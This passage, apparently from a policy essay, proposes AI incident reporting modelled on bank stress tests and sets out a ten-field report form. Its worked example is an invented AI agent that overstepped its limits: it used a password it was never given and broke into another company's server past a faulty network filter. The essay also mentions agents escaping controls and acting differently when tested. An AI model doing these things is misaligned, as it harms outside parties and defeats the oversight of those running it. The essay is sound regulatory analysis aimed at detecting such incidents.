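The Fed normally turns its stress test results into a capital requirement, so a bank can't ignore them. AI has no equivalent of the capital that absorbs a bank's losses. A rule requiring developers to fix certain faults before they release a model or let agents work outside a closed test environment could serve a similar purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. Whether a bad finding had any effect would depend on the details of the legislation.

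### Reporting fast enough

Quarterly reporting may be too slow for AI. If developers had 45 days after each quarter to file, a regulator might not learn of a July 1 incident until mid-November, when the developer might already have replaced the model. The Fed's newest reporting fields will take effect nine quarters later than it first proposed, a delay that would span several generations of AI models.

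A stress test can miss serious risks if its model is not updated. Before the financial crisis, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a model calibrated on 1993 data and never updated it. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* attributes the lack of updates partly to a legal duty to inform the companies fully of any changes. In the model's worst scenario, house prices fell 13%, but they actually fell 18%. Both companies passed the test easily and later needed $191 billion in bailout money.

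An AI regulator could require developers to report serious incidents within days and to send quarterly totals from which it could calculate rates. The law could define the purpose of the reports and let the regulator update the fields, as Mehta proposes. Developers would be less certain about what they must report, but a precise list in the law would soon cover the wrong risks.

Faster reports don't help if nobody has yet understood the incident. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not realise its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If one team builds a model in three months and another needs five months to review it, unresolved questions will accumulate unless the developer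 waits or the review gets faster. The two numbers don't measure safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

### A minimal report on agent incidents

A ten-field report would be enough to start. The entries below describe an invented case in which an AI agent broke into another company's server while repairing software.

| Field | Entry | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
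| Model and version | Version 3.2, unreleased | Links incidents that involve the same model |
| Setting | Internal work | Separates training, evaluations, internal work and customer use |
| Task and permissions | Repair a software test, with no internet access | Shows what the agent was allowed to do |
| Unauthorised action | Used a password it had not been given | Allows comparison, if chosen from a fixed list |
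| Systems affected | One server at another company | Shows who needs to know |
| Key dates | Began May 3, first alert May 6, understood June 20 | Shows how long the problem went unrecognised |
| Safeguard that failed | Network filter, set up wrongly | Reveals repeated weaknesses |
| How it ended | Staff shut down 12 agents on June 20 | Shows whether a person or an automatic control stopped it |
| Source of evidence | Network log that the agents could not alter | Indicates how far to trust the other entries |
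| Search for similar cases | 200,000 runs searched, two more cases found | Provides a total for calculating a rate |

None of the fields contains weights or a customer's conversation. An examiner could check most entries against a log, although which safeguard failed may be a matter of judgement. If three safeguards could each have stopped the agent, the developer might name the one that is easiest to fix.

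A developer could fill in some of the fields from records it should already have. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. With this register, the developer could copy the task and permissions from an entry made before the incident, so it couldn't later claim that the agent had been allowed to do more.

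The regulator could use the reports to spot slow investigations and weaknesses shared across companies. In the invented case, the developer took 45 days from the first alert to understand what had happened. If most of its incidents took that long, its monitoring would need attention even if no single incident did much harm. If agents at three companies escaped through the same brand of network filter, the regulator could warn its other users. No single developer could see that pattern, just as no single bank can see how much a hedge fund owes other banks.

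Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would be risky. Suppose Developer A has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while Developer B has 20 and detects 20%. A reports eight and B reports four, so B looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents and missed most of them. The last field helps a little because it shows how many runs each company searched, but it doesn't show how well the company searched them. A regulator could test that by having an independent team plant some harmless incidents and counting how many the developer finds.

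Other questions would still need direct access to a model:

- Would the agent have stopped if it had met a working network filter, or looked for a way around it?
- Does the next version do the same thing, and does it succeed more often?
- Did the agent behave differently because it thought it was in a test?
- Did training produce the behaviour, and would more training remove it or only teach the model to hide it?

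An evaluator could answer the first two questions by recreating the task on the developer's servers and running both versions many times. The third might require reading the agent's reasoning or its activations. The last might require fine-tuning and access to the training data. For all of these, the regulator would need the developer to keep the model involved in a serious incident, along with its logs and instructions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not test the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. A rule requiring developers to keep such a model in secure storage for a year would let an evaluator test it without redeploying it.
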